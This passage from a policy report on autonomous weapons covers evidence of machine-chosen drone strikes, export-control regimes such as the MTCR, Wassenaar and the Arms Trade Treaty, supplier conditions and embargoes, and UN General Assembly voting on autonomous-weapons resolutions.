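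| Harop, India–Pakistan, 2025 | Unknown | Wreckage Pakistan displayed | Wreckage does not show the mode |
| YIHA III, India–Pakistan, 2025 | Unknown | Wreckage India displayed | Could fly to coordinates or search |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | UN Panel's description | No published evidence of the mode |
| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | Machine-chosen within set limits | The maker's account | Deaths inferred afterwards |
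| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Machine-chosen within narrow limits | Code and hardware in wreckage | Investigators from one side |

The weapons graded unknown are all exports or joint products, used in wars where few independent specialists could examine them. The two machine-chosen cases come from a war with many such specialists. The table therefore partly reflects where people have looked, and doesn't reliably show which armies use the most autonomy.

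### Are autonomous weapons already in routine use?

GIGA (2026), a policy paper from a Hamburg research institute, describes "heavy" deployment of autonomous weapon systems in recent conflicts in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) also refers to growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in several current wars. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) makes the narrower claim that such machines have already killed soldiers and civilians, and cites the Ukrainian test and the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

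The narrower claim holds up reasonably well. Each of the two cases has a weakness, but it is more likely than not that software chose a target in at least one of them. The broader claim does not follow from the examples given for it. GIGA's table lists two systems as deployed in Ukraine, the Switchblade and the Shahed-136, and classes both as having a human in the loop. That label is awkward for the Shahed, since nobody steers the standard version in flight, but a person does choose where it goes, so neither weapon meets the US definition that GIGA discusses. Deen's examples from Ukraine and Sudan are drone attacks that killed many people and destroyed homes and hospitals, but he gives no evidence that software chose the targets. Drones have become routine in both wars, but this does not establish the broader claim.

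Autonomous weapons are in routine use in some narrower roles. Armies have run automatic air defences for decades, and the Harpy's way of hunting radars dates from the 1980s. The ICRC told the Geneva experts in 2021 that autonomous weapons were mostly used against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. Kallenborn argued that the kind of target matters partly because a child does not carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. The known machine-chosen strikes in Ukraine involved soldiers, a truck and a petrol station in a city, which is well outside the pattern the ICRC described.

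Autonomous strikes on people could still be common but unnoticed, as Kallenborn's point about identical appearances implies. In Ukraine this is somewhat unlikely. Specialists there publish what they find in wreckage, and they would probably have found more examples before 2026 if thousands of drones had carried target-recognition code without any link to an operator. Meduza's summary mentions wreckage of this type from before the July attack, and Ukrainian officials date the Russian tests to no earlier than May. There was no comparable effort in Libya or Karabakh to take weapons apart and publish the results, so the lack of proof from those wars is much weaker evidence that such strikes were rare.

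## What conditions come with the weapons when they are sold?

A company normally needs a licence from its government to export a weapon, so officials can intervene before the weapon is used. They can refuse the sale, limit how the buyer may use the weapon, or require the company to leave out some software. Two voluntary regimes and one treaty guide these decisions, but none was written with autonomous targeting in mind.

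### Two regimes and a treaty

The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It treats drones as a kind of missile. The MTCR's summary places drones that exceed 500 kilograms of payload and 300 kilometres of range in Category I, the strictest class. Member governments should have "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). They may approve one on "rare occasions", if the buyer's government promises not to pass on the drone or copies of it without consent. The MTCR's guidelines prohibit exporting factories for Category I drones. Category II includes other drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, and governments have more discretion over those.

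The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, has no such presumption. Its members agree on a list of military goods and a list of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Each member writes the lists into its own law, so exporters must ask permission to sell listed goods, but each government decides for itself whether to grant it. Members, who include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, can change the lists only by consensus.

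The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 legally binds its parties not to export weapons that they know the buyer would use for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. In other cases, the exporting state must assess whether the buyer could use the weapons to commit serious violations of the laws of war or of human rights, consider steps to reduce that risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains. An official could count weak human control as part of the risk, but the treaty does not require this, and it does not mention software.

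The MTCR publishes a list of its 35 members, and BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, lists the Wassenaar states in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743*.

| State | MTCR | Wassenaar | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Member | Signed; announced in 2019 that it would not join |
| China | Not a member; agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines | No | Party since 2020 |
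| Israel | No | No | Signed, not ratified |
| Ukraine | Member | Member | Signed, not ratified |
| Turkey | Member since 1997 | Member | Signed, not ratified |
| UAE | No | No | Signed, not ratified |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Indonesia, Vietnam | No | No | No |

These arrangements mainly restrain exporters, so whether a buyer has joined them matters little until it starts selling weapons itself, as the UAE now does. The UAE government told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that it needed no policy on Category I drones because it neither made nor exported them, but press and expert reports name it as an exporter.

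Turkey's position is more awkward because it has joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, which keeps it out of Category I, but the Akinci falls into that category because it carries about 1,500 kilograms and can stay in the air for a day. Baykar has signed Akinci contracts with 16 countries, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that Category I exports should happen only on "rare occasions". The Akinci factories discussed for Saudi Arabia and Indonesia are even harder to reconcile with the ban on exporting production facilities, unless the plants only assemble kits. Ankara may reason, as Washington now does, that a slow propeller aircraft is not really a missile. The regime has no way to penalise a member that exports on that basis.

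### How autonomy slips through

Suppose a Turkish company sells a Southeast Asian ministry a one-way attack drone with a 30-kilogram warhead, a range of 250 kilometres and an endurance of two and a half hours. The company later sends two software updates.

| Stage | Who picks the target | MTCR | Munitions list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Operator | Below the thresholds | Needs a licence as a military drone |
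| First update marks vehicles on the screen | Operator | No change | Probably needs a licence as military software |
| Second update attacks vehicles it recognises | Software | No change | Same treatment as the first update |
| Buyer's engineers add their own recognition software | Software | No change | Nothing crosses a border, so no licence |

The drone becomes an autonomous weapon at the third stage while staying far below the missile regime's thresholds. An American Reaper, whose operator chooses each target, exceeds both thresholds and so falls into the class that governments should normally refuse to export. This is reasonable for a regime meant to stop nuclear delivery, because a drone with a 30-kilogram warhead is poorly suited to carrying a nuclear weapon. But as a result, the regime puts its strongest restraint on the drone under closer human control.

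A Turkish official would probably still have to license the second update. SIPRI explains that AI models, algorithms and training data may count as controlled "software" or "technology", which have their own entries on the munitions list. But the official would not learn about the change that matters from the entry, and a broad licence for the original sale might already cover later software.

The lists cover technology related to autonomous target selection but do not name it. The UK government's *UK Military List* (2025), which uses the numbering of the Wassenaar munitions list, covers "target acquisition" systems, recognition equipment and "autonomous programmable vehicles". The last phrase describes a vehicle that follows a program, which could be a flight to fixed coordinates. The entries for missiles, fire control and uncrewed aircraft do not distinguish between systems where a person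 chooses the target and systems where software does.

American export rules for commercial drones depend on the drone's endurance, range and sensors. A cheap drone with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation instruments faces stricter controls, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, because a buyer could remove the equipment and use it elsewhere. Officials also review a drone as a military item if its maker adds even one feature for a military customer that a civilian version would lack. Software that attacks people would presumably count as such a feature, but so would many others unrelated to targeting.

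China's revised export control list, in force since 18 November 2026, has the entry most closely related to human control. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the list covers radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. The number of aircraft per station can affect how closely a crew checks each target, but the rule does not count aircraft per person or cover who approves an attack.

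*LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020), a paper from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, separates "control by design", which limits what a weapon can do, from "control in use", which depends on how people operate it. An export control list could in principle cover design by adding an entry for software that selects and attacks targets. Negotiators would have to define that software narrowly enough to exclude missile defences and old radar-hunting munitions, or accept that exports of those would also need licences under the new entry.

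GIGA doubts that any list could work. Its paper argues that the critical technology is software that anyone can write anywhere, send across borders instantly and run on ordinary hardware, and that Iran built its drones with civilian parts and expertise despite decades of sanctions. The argument is strong for recognition software but weaker for a finished weapon such as the K2, which has a factory, a known maker and an export licence. Conditions on how a buyer uses a drone could also still work, because they do not depend on keeping the technology secret.

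### How Washington and Beijing changed their rules

The United States first proposed loosening the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules for drones in 2017. After failing to win consensus among the other members, it began in July 2020 to treat large drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which removed the presumption that exports would be denied. Ford (2020), the State Department official responsible, made the official case for this change in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. President Biden kept the policy, and in January 2025 he told agencies to be more flexible towards partners with strong export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*.

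The State Department went further on 15 September 2025, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) compares the new treatment to that of the F-16. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to become the leading drone supplier instead of "ceding that space to Turkey and China". *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change could allow a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9 drones to proceed.

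The guidelines did not change, and analysts disagree about whether the looser American reading of them was wise. *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025) argues that the strict reading had kept America's most advanced drones off the market. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls the change modest and wants more radical reform. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could justify loosening them later for conventionally armed missiles. That risk matters for middle powers because a government that compares large drones to fighter jets could approve the sale of Kizilelma, which Baykar has promised to Indonesia. Kizilelma's published top speed of about Mach 0.9 is too fast for the American exception of 2020.

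The United States has also eased export controls on smaller drones. Since 13 August 2026, commercial models that can fly for less than three hours mostly need no licence, though limits on military users remain, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026). The previous flight-time limit was 30 minutes.

China has tightened some of its drone export controls and eased others. On 5 August it began a strict case-by-case review of drone items bound for the United States (Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026)). New rules in November tightened controls on autopilots, engines and communications equipment but let exporters of many shorter-range drones use a simpler procedure. Both governments now use three hours of endurance as an important threshold.

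China requires exporters to declare the intended use and end user to customs and penalizes them if the buyer uses the goods differently, according to Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026). The rules cover dual-use goods and parts, not finished military drones such as the CH-4, but they affect any middle power whose factories use Chinese components. Beijing will learn more about what those factories make and can withhold parts, though it is uncertain how evenly it will do so. Ukraine welcomed the rules because they cover parts for Russia's Shahed-type drones, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Militarnyi expects that Russia could still get parts with Beijing's approval and that Ukraine could face delays.

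### What buyers have to promise

American conditions are the best documented. US law restricts how buyers may use American weapons and forbids them to pass the weapons on without permission. US officials check how exported drones are used, and some models come with stricter inspections and security rules. Buyers of Category I drones must also consult the US government periodically about how they use them. Under the 2015 and 2018 drone export policies, buyers should also obey the laws of war and, where appropriate, train operators to reduce the risk of unintended harm.

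Of the known conditions, the training principle comes closest to requiring human control. It implies that a drone has an operator, but does not require the operator to approve each strike. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own rule on human judgement, does not bind foreign armies, and the Political Declaration does not commit its endorsers to require anything of their customers.

Israel's 2007 export law requires a company to get one licence before marketing a weapon abroad and another before exporting it. The law followed a dispute over the Harpy, an autonomous munition that Israel sold to China in the 1990s. In 2004 China sent several back for work that the United States regarded as an upgrade. The United States pressed Israel not to return them upgraded and restricted defence cooperation until Israel agreed to tighter controls. A supplier can therefore refuse to upgrade an autonomous weapon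 years after selling it, although the United States was worried about Taiwan, not human control.

Chinese and Turkish contracts are secret. Under China's published principles for arms exports, a sale should help the buyer defend itself and should not harm regional peace or interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. A government that takes non-interference seriously is unlikely to tell a foreign army who must approve a strike. Turkish companies need an export permit and a certificate that identifies the end user, which help control where a weapon goes but not how its crew uses it.

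None of the conditions these four suppliers are known to impose requires a person to approve an attack. A secret clause could exist, but a company would have good reason to disclose it. When critics accused STM of selling a killer robot, its chief executive defended the Kargu-2 by describing how an operator presses a button, and did not cite any obligation on the buyer.

### Canadian cameras in Turkish drones

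The TB2 originally relied on a camera turret from Wescam, a Canadian subsidiary of the American company L3Harris. Canada suspended new arms export permits for Turkey in October 2019, after Turkish forces entered north-eastern Syria, but later made an exception for the turrets. It suspended the turret permits too in October 2020, when footage from Nagorno-Karabakh suggested that Azerbaijan was using Canadian cameras. In April 2021, after an investigation, Canada cancelled 29 permits. The foreign minister, Marc Garneau, concluded that the use of the cameras in Karabakh was inconsistent with assurances Turkey had given.

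Turkey's promise to Canada about end use failed at its main purpose. Canada acted only after the cameras had turned up in the war, when Turkey had already supplied the drones to Azerbaijan. Canada had no practical way to make Azerbaijan stop using them.

Baykar kept growing despite the embargo, reporting exports of $664 million in 2021 and $1.18 billion in 2022. By November 2020 it was testing the TB2 with a turret that Aselsan had been developing before the embargo. Rotax, the Austrian maker of the TB2's engine, had also halted deliveries to countries whose use of its engines was unclear, and Baykar's later TB3 uses a Turkish engine.

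Those figures do not prove that the embargo helped. The Karabakh war raised demand for the TB2 at the same time, which could have hidden losses from delays or a less capable camera. Turkey also kept asking Canada to lift the ban, and Canada did so in January 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO. Turkey would have had less reason to bargain over Canadian parts if it had no further use for them. The embargo most likely set Turkey back in the short term and sped up a replacement it already wanted.

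The longer-term effect on control is clearer. While each TB2 carried a Canadian camera, Canada could object when Turkey wanted to sell the drone to a third country. Canada has no say over a TB2 with an Aselsan camera turret, and Aselsan now sells turrets abroad as well. If the buyer can learn to make the embargoed part, the supplier can use its influence only once, so an embargo works best when the buyer is not close to having a substitute.

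### Emirati supplies and the war in Sudan

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023. In January 2024, UN experts who monitor the arms embargo on Darfur said there were credible allegations that the UAE was flying weapons to the RSF through Amdjarass, in eastern Chad. The UAE denies arming either side and says its flights carried humanitarian aid, including supplies for a field hospital.

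The most specific evidence concerns weapons from third countries. In May 2025 Amnesty International identified remains of a GB50A guided bomb from a March drone strike that killed 13 people in North Darfur. It also identified an AH-4 howitzer that the RSF had left in Khartoum. The Chinese state company Norinco made both, and markings on the bomb dated it to 2024. Amnesty concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them, partly because SIPRI data show the UAE as the only known importer of the AH-4. An Emirati official, Salem Aljaberi, replied that the AH-4 had been on the international market for nearly a decade, so nobody could assume that only one country had bought or transferred it.

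The Emirati objection has some merit, because SIPRI can record only the deals it learns of, and no public shipping document traces the bomb from Norinco through Abu Dhabi to Darfur. The source is also harder to identify because six outside states are involved in the war, by the count in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). But several independent findings point to Emirati supply. Amnesty had earlier identified Emirati-made armoured vehicles with French defensive equipment in Sudan, and Bulgaria stated that it had not authorised the re-export of Bulgarian mortar rounds that were sold to the UAE and later found in Sudan. Emirati supply is therefore much more likely than not, although the evidence for any single item is weaker than the evidence taken together.

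No court has settled the matter. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice for complicity in genocide, but the court dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts.

China and the UAE have different legal duties in this case. China is a party to the Arms Trade Treaty, which obliges it to take steps against diversion, while the UAE has only signed it. The UN embargo at the time covered Darfur but not Khartoum, so the same transfer could be lawful or unlawful depending on where the weapon ended up. Whether the UAE also broke a promise to China depends on a contract that neither government has published.

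None of the weapons that Amnesty identified chooses its own targets. The case still matters for autonomy because a re-exported drone still has its original software. A supplier may have trained the first buyer's crews and approved software updates, but an armed group that receives the drone through an intermediary does not receive that training or take on the buyer's obligations.

### Writing human control into a contract

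A sales contract could include conditions that the control lists leave out. The clauses below turn control by design and control in use into terms that a seller could at least partly check.

| Clause | What it would require | How the seller could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | No mode that attacks unprompted; any update that adds one needs the seller's consent | Inspect the software during maintenance | Buyer may install its own software |
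| Records | Ground station stores who approved each strike | Examine the records after an incident | Buyer may withhold them |
| Testing | Seller supplies error rates; buyer runs its own trials before use | Compare trial reports | A test range may not resemble a war |
| Training | Crews learn when the software fails and practise calling off attacks | Run or certify the courses | Commanders can still demand speed |

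How much a human-control clause constrains the buyer depends on its wording. A promise to maintain "appropriate" control would let a buyer describe almost any practice as compliant. A list of permitted software versions is narrower but easier to verify, and it would deal with the second update in the earlier example. It would also make the buyer more dependent on the seller, so governments with their own arms industries would resist it.

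Testing clauses have the best prospects because they serve the buyer. An Emirati or Vietnamese lawyer reviewing a weapon under Additional Protocol I needs test data that sellers rarely offer at arms fairs. The buying ministry also has a commercial interest in knowing how often a new drone hits the wrong target.

The usual objection to strict conditions is that buyers will go to a less demanding seller. Saudi Arabia and the UAE turned to Chinese drones when Washington would not sell them American ones, but that shows the effect of a refusal rather than of a condition. In a closer test, the UAE suspended talks in December 2021 on a $23 billion package of American F-35 jets and Reaper drones, citing "sovereign operational restrictions" among its reasons. Reuters reported the following September that Baykar had delivered 20 armed drones to the UAE. The disputed restrictions were meant to protect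 American technology, not to ensure human control, but a buyer that objects to limits on where it may fly a jet will probably also object to limits on its targeting software.

Conditions are hardest to impose and enforce on cheap, replaceable weapons. A buyer of small attack drones can find another maker within weeks, and the maker has little reason to inspect thousands of drones that will each fly once. Sellers have more leverage over buyers of a network such as Anduril's Lattice, which needs constant updates and which few companies can match. Buyers have accepted heavy American conditions for Patriot missiles for the same reason.

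Sellers could also agree on common clauses, so that none gains by leaving them out. The United States tried something similar in 2016 with a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones. About 50 states endorsed it, but China and Israel did not, and it never led to agreed standards. The missile regime is also a discouraging precedent, because the United States loosened its own interpretation of the rules once sellers outside the regime, and Turkey within it, were winning customers. Turkey would now be the most important participant in an agreement on armed drones, because it has recently made more export sales of them than any other country. A clause in Turkish contracts would cover more air forces than one in American contracts, but Turkey uses its lack of conditions to attract buyers.

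## How do these states vote and argue at the United Nations?

Votes at the United Nations are public, unlike most arms contracts. Since 2023 the General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about autonomous weapons. No single state can block these resolutions. Indonesia and Vietnam are only observers at the Geneva talks, but in the Assembly their votes count the same as Russia's.

### Four years of votes

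Member states vote on each resolution twice. The First Committee, where all 193 have a seat, usually votes in early November, and the General Assembly's plenary votes in December.

| Vote | Result |
|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | 164 in favour, 5 against, 8 abstaining |
| 2023, plenary | 152 in favour, 4 against, 11 abstaining |
| 2024, First Committee | 161 in favour, 3 against, 13 abstaining |
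| 2024, plenary | 166 in favour, 3 against, 15 abstaining |
| 2025, First Committee | 156 in favour, 5 against, 8 abstaining |
| 2025, plenary | 164 in favour, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
| 2026, First Committee | 163 in favour |

Attendance varies a good deal, so a committee total from one year is not comparable with a plenary total from another. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2026 figure, which should be compared with the committee's earlier totals of 164, 161 and 156. By that measure, support is about where it started.

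Higher attendance also accounts for most of the apparent growth in plenary support, from 152 yes votes in 2023 to 166 in 2024. The roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) show that 17 of the new yes votes came from states that had not voted the year before, many of them small. Only four came from states that had opposed the text or abstained: the UAE, Madagascar, Mali and Niger. Seven states moved from yes to abstention.

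The next table gives plenary votes for the six states and some others whose arguments matter here. "Yes or absent" marks a state that neither voted against the text nor abstained.

| State | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| UAE | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
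| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes or absent |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Sponsored the draft |
| Mexico | Yes | Yes | Sponsored the draft |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these states changed sides between the committee and the plenary in 2023. In committee, India voted no, and Turkey, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

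The two regions in this study vote differently. All ten states that then belonged to ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, voted yes in both 2023 and 2024. Among the six Gulf monarchies, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar supported the text from the start and the UAE joined them in 2024, leaving Saudi Arabia as the only one that did not support it.

Few states followed the United States when it reversed its position in 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six opponents, of which the United States, Israel and Burundi were new. Argentina, which had voted yes in the two previous years, abstained. But the UAE, which was about to form a drone venture with an American company, voted yes, as did India. Buying American weapons does not seem to make a state vote with the United States, at least on this subject.

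### What governments say

Many governments explained their votes when the committee took up the first resolution on 1 November 2023, and the UN General Assembly (2023) published a verbatim record.

Turkey's delegate called autonomous weapons without meaningful human control "undesirable" and in conflict with the laws of war. Unlike campaigners who describe these weapons in similar terms, he argued that existing law is enough because it already applies to them. He also named the 1949 Geneva Conventions as the source of the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, a rule lawyers usually trace to customary law and Additional Protocol I, which Turkey has not joined.

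Turkey feared a process that would compete with the one in Geneva, and worried that rules on dual-use technology could restrict its access to civilian research. It also complained that states had not agreed on a definition, without which a binding text "might be open to abuse". It wanted to begin with a code of conduct and confidence-building measures.

In 2023 Turkey's delegate said that agreeing on a working definition would help states reach consensus on everything else. The Geneva group agreed on one in September 2026, and Turkey joined the consensus but still opposed any step towards a binding instrument. The lack of a definition was therefore probably never the main obstacle. Turkey has kept to its other argument, that existing law is sufficient, which suits a government whose companies sell drones with few known conditions.

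Saudi Arabia was one of only five states that abstained in 2023 on a voluntary framework for managing ammunition safely, and one of five in 2025 on a resolution about military AI in general. Turkey did not abstain on either. Saudi Arabia's reasons are harder to document, but judging by these votes, its reluctance looks like a general wariness of new UN texts on weapons and may have little to do with autonomy.

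India objected in 2023 that the draft went beyond "lethal" autonomous weapons, duplicated the work in Geneva and used concepts, such as regional stability, that states had not agreed on. It cast the only vote against a paragraph expressing concern about an arms race and regional stability. India softened its vote to an abstention on the 2024 resolution even though that resolution created talks in New York, so its objection to duplication does not explain the change.

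Pakistan voted for every paragraph that India opposed. Its delegate wanted a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, and thought other UN bodies could work on military AI at the same time. Pakistan has also long argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons could upset strategic stability, the balance that keeps nuclear-armed rivals from attacking each other. It has an obvious interest in rules that bind both it and India, its larger and richer neighbour. But the rules it proposes could also cover the attack drone it developed with Turkey.

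Indonesia has often spoken in the committee for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that has called for a binding instrument. Vietnam is also a member, and both states' yes votes match the group's position. Membership does not guarantee a yes vote, since India and Saudi Arabia also belong. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists the 21 original sponsors of the 2025 draft. Neither Indonesia nor Vietnam is among them, and the Philippines is the only ASEAN member.

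Among the larger middle powers, Brazil and Mexico press hardest for a treaty. Brazil chaired the Geneva group in 2022 and 2023, and in September 2025 it spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, as Automated Decision Research reports. In 2023 Brazil's delegate blamed the delay on governments with "ambitions to develop those capabilities", which he said wanted to learn what the weapons could do before accepting limits on them. He did not name any country, but the description fits Turkey.

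The United States changed its vote on the resolution more than its position. In 2023 it was "pleased to support" the resolution, but it opposed any parallel process and thought the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. It opposed the 2025 text, which called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", a step the United States had always resisted. But the text cannot fully explain this vote, because the United States also opposed two wider resolutions on military AI that autumn, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes.

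### Do states near wars grow more tolerant?

In 2024 Alexander Hoppenbrouwers argued that states near conflicts become more tolerant of autonomous weapons as they acquire them. This is plausible, because a government that expects to fight soon worries more about jamming and a shortage of soldiers than about a hypothetical treaty, and once it owns such weapons, a treaty could make it give them up.

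The 2024 plenary vote at first looks like strong confirmation. Seven states moved from yes to abstention: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Ukraine and Nicaragua. All but Nicaragua were at war with Russia or close to the fighting, and Poland and Romania had bought Turkish TB2s.

A year later the pattern had mostly gone, and only Poland and Nicaragua still abstained. The war had not ended and none of the others had given up its drones, so the most likely explanation is the change in the resolution's text. The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York. Poland had told the committee in 2023 that forums other than Geneva lacked the expertise and did not balance humanitarian concerns against military necessity. The 2025 text returned the task to the CCW in Geneva.

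A preference for Geneva does not by itself explain the abstentions, because Japan shared that preference and still voted yes in 2024. States near Russia were evidently quicker than others to abstain over a procedural worry, though Finland and Norway, which border Russia, were not.

The other cases are mixed:

- Israel moved from abstention to no while at war, which fits, but it did so in the same year as the United States.
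- India went from abstention to yes in 2025, months after it fought Pakistan with drones and loitering munitions on both sides.
- The UAE moved to yes in 2024. It had fought in Yemen, and Houthi missiles and drones had struck Abu Dhabi in 2022. Its votes in 2024 and 2025 came before Iran's much larger attacks.
- Turkey abstained every year, although its industry grew enormously over the period.

So the voting record gives the argument weak support at best. It is also a poor test of the argument, because the resolutions are not binding. Voting yes did not commit the UAE to anything, and it later ordered 50 Omen drones. A government can become more tolerant of these weapons while its diplomats vote as before, or even support the resolutions more often.

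Opponents also influenced the wording. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) criticises a few highly militarised states for getting that year's text cut back, and the campaign called the 2025 version "a modest approach". Each text from 2023 to 2025 was mild, but the last was not the mildest. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report, in 2024 it arranged talks open to every state, and in 2025 it mentioned negotiations.

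Fewer states support stronger commitments. The 2026 resolution won 163 votes in committee. At the Review Conference that November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules.

Turkey and Saudi Arabia abstained three years in a row, although joining the majority would have placed no legal obligation on them. Their abstentions are therefore better evidence of their views than the UAE's yes vote is of a change in its position.

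### A treaty made outside the CCW

Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding measures at the Review Conference, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), which was enough to block them under the consensus rule. Supporters of a treaty can avoid this rule by going through the General Assembly, which can open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A group of governments can also convene its own conference, as Canada and Norway did for the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

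The campaign Stop Killer Robots prefers the General Assembly as a forum. After the 2025 consultations, it urged states to meet again in New York and to aim for negotiations in 2026. It had earlier reported that more than 120 states wanted such negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). Its later figure was 98, probably because that count covered only the positions of states at the Geneva conference.

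Supporters of moving the negotiations from Geneva to the General Assembly usually argue that it would be faster, but access matters more for Southeast Asia. Indonesia and Vietnam are outside the CCW, but they would help to write a treaty negotiated under the Assembly and could sign it without joining the CCW first.

Such treaties can also influence states that never join. In the 2023 debate India, which is outside the landmine treaty, told the committee that it observes a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines. Singapore has indefinite moratoriums on exporting both mines and cluster munitions, although it rejects a blanket ban on either. It made its mine moratorium indefinite in February 1998, two months after the landmine treaty opened for signature, and declared its cluster munitions moratorium in November 2008, a month before the cluster munitions treaty opened. The timing suggests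 that the treaties, or the campaigns behind them, influenced states that refused to sign. Similar restraint among sellers of autonomous weapons would affect more armies than most votes do. It would be harder to verify than a moratorium on mines, because a drone may become autonomous after an update.

The objections come partly from states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Brazil stayed out of the negotiations on cluster munitions because it thought a parallel process would weaken the CCW, and it still abstains on the yearly resolution supporting the resulting treaty. In 2023 its delegate complained that the treaty permits munitions with sophisticated mechanisms that only a few advanced industries can make. Rules on autonomous weapons could create a similar disparity. A rule that allowed only systems with very low error rates would favour countries with large test ranges and plenty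 of data, and would make a producer such as Vietnam choose between complying and protecting its own industry.

Egypt voted for the 2023 resolution and insisted that an algorithm must never fully control a decision to kill. But it abstained on the landmine and cluster munitions resolutions, in part because states had drafted both treaties outside the UN. Negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly would meet Egypt's objection but not Brazil's. Russia would reject negotiations either there or outside the UN, since it opposed even a discussion in New York.

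It is also unclear which states would join a treaty on autonomous weapons. By October 2025 the nuclear ban treaty had 95 signatories and 74 parties, none of them a state with nuclear weapons. The landmine treaty had far wider support, but in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. These decisions are better evidence for Hoppenbrouwers's argument than the votes on autonomous weapons, since leaving a treaty has consequences for a government.

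The six states have a mixed record of joining arms treaties. Turkey, Qatar and Indonesia joined the landmine treaty. Indonesia and Vietnam joined the nuclear ban, but neither had nuclear weapons to give up. None of the six is a full party to the treaty on cluster munitions or to the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted by vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Turkey's membership of the landmine treaty shows that it doesn't refuse such agreements on principle, but it was not a leading exporter of mines when it joined in 2003.

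A treaty without Turkey, Israel, China, Russia and the United States would leave out most of the suppliers in this study. It could still give buyers a common standard, and suppliers sometimes join late, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. On balance, the case for starting negotiations now is weak, mainly because Brazil and similar states would probably wait for the Geneva group to finish in 2028.

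The case for threatening to start talks outside the CCW is stronger. When Norway launched talks on cluster munitions in 2007, the United States dropped its opposition to negotiating on them within the CCW. Those negotiations collapsed in 2011, with many governments judging the draft too weak, so the threat led to negotiations but no rule. A threat would also have to be credible. Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised governments in August to declare in the First Committee that they intended to begin negotiating urgently, but the 163 votes that followed did not commit any government to do so.

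### Regional declarations

In three regional statements, groups of states have called for a binding international instrument with prohibitions and regulations. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments issued the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica in February 2023. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration that September, and West African states issued the Freetown Communiqué in Sierra Leone in April 2024.

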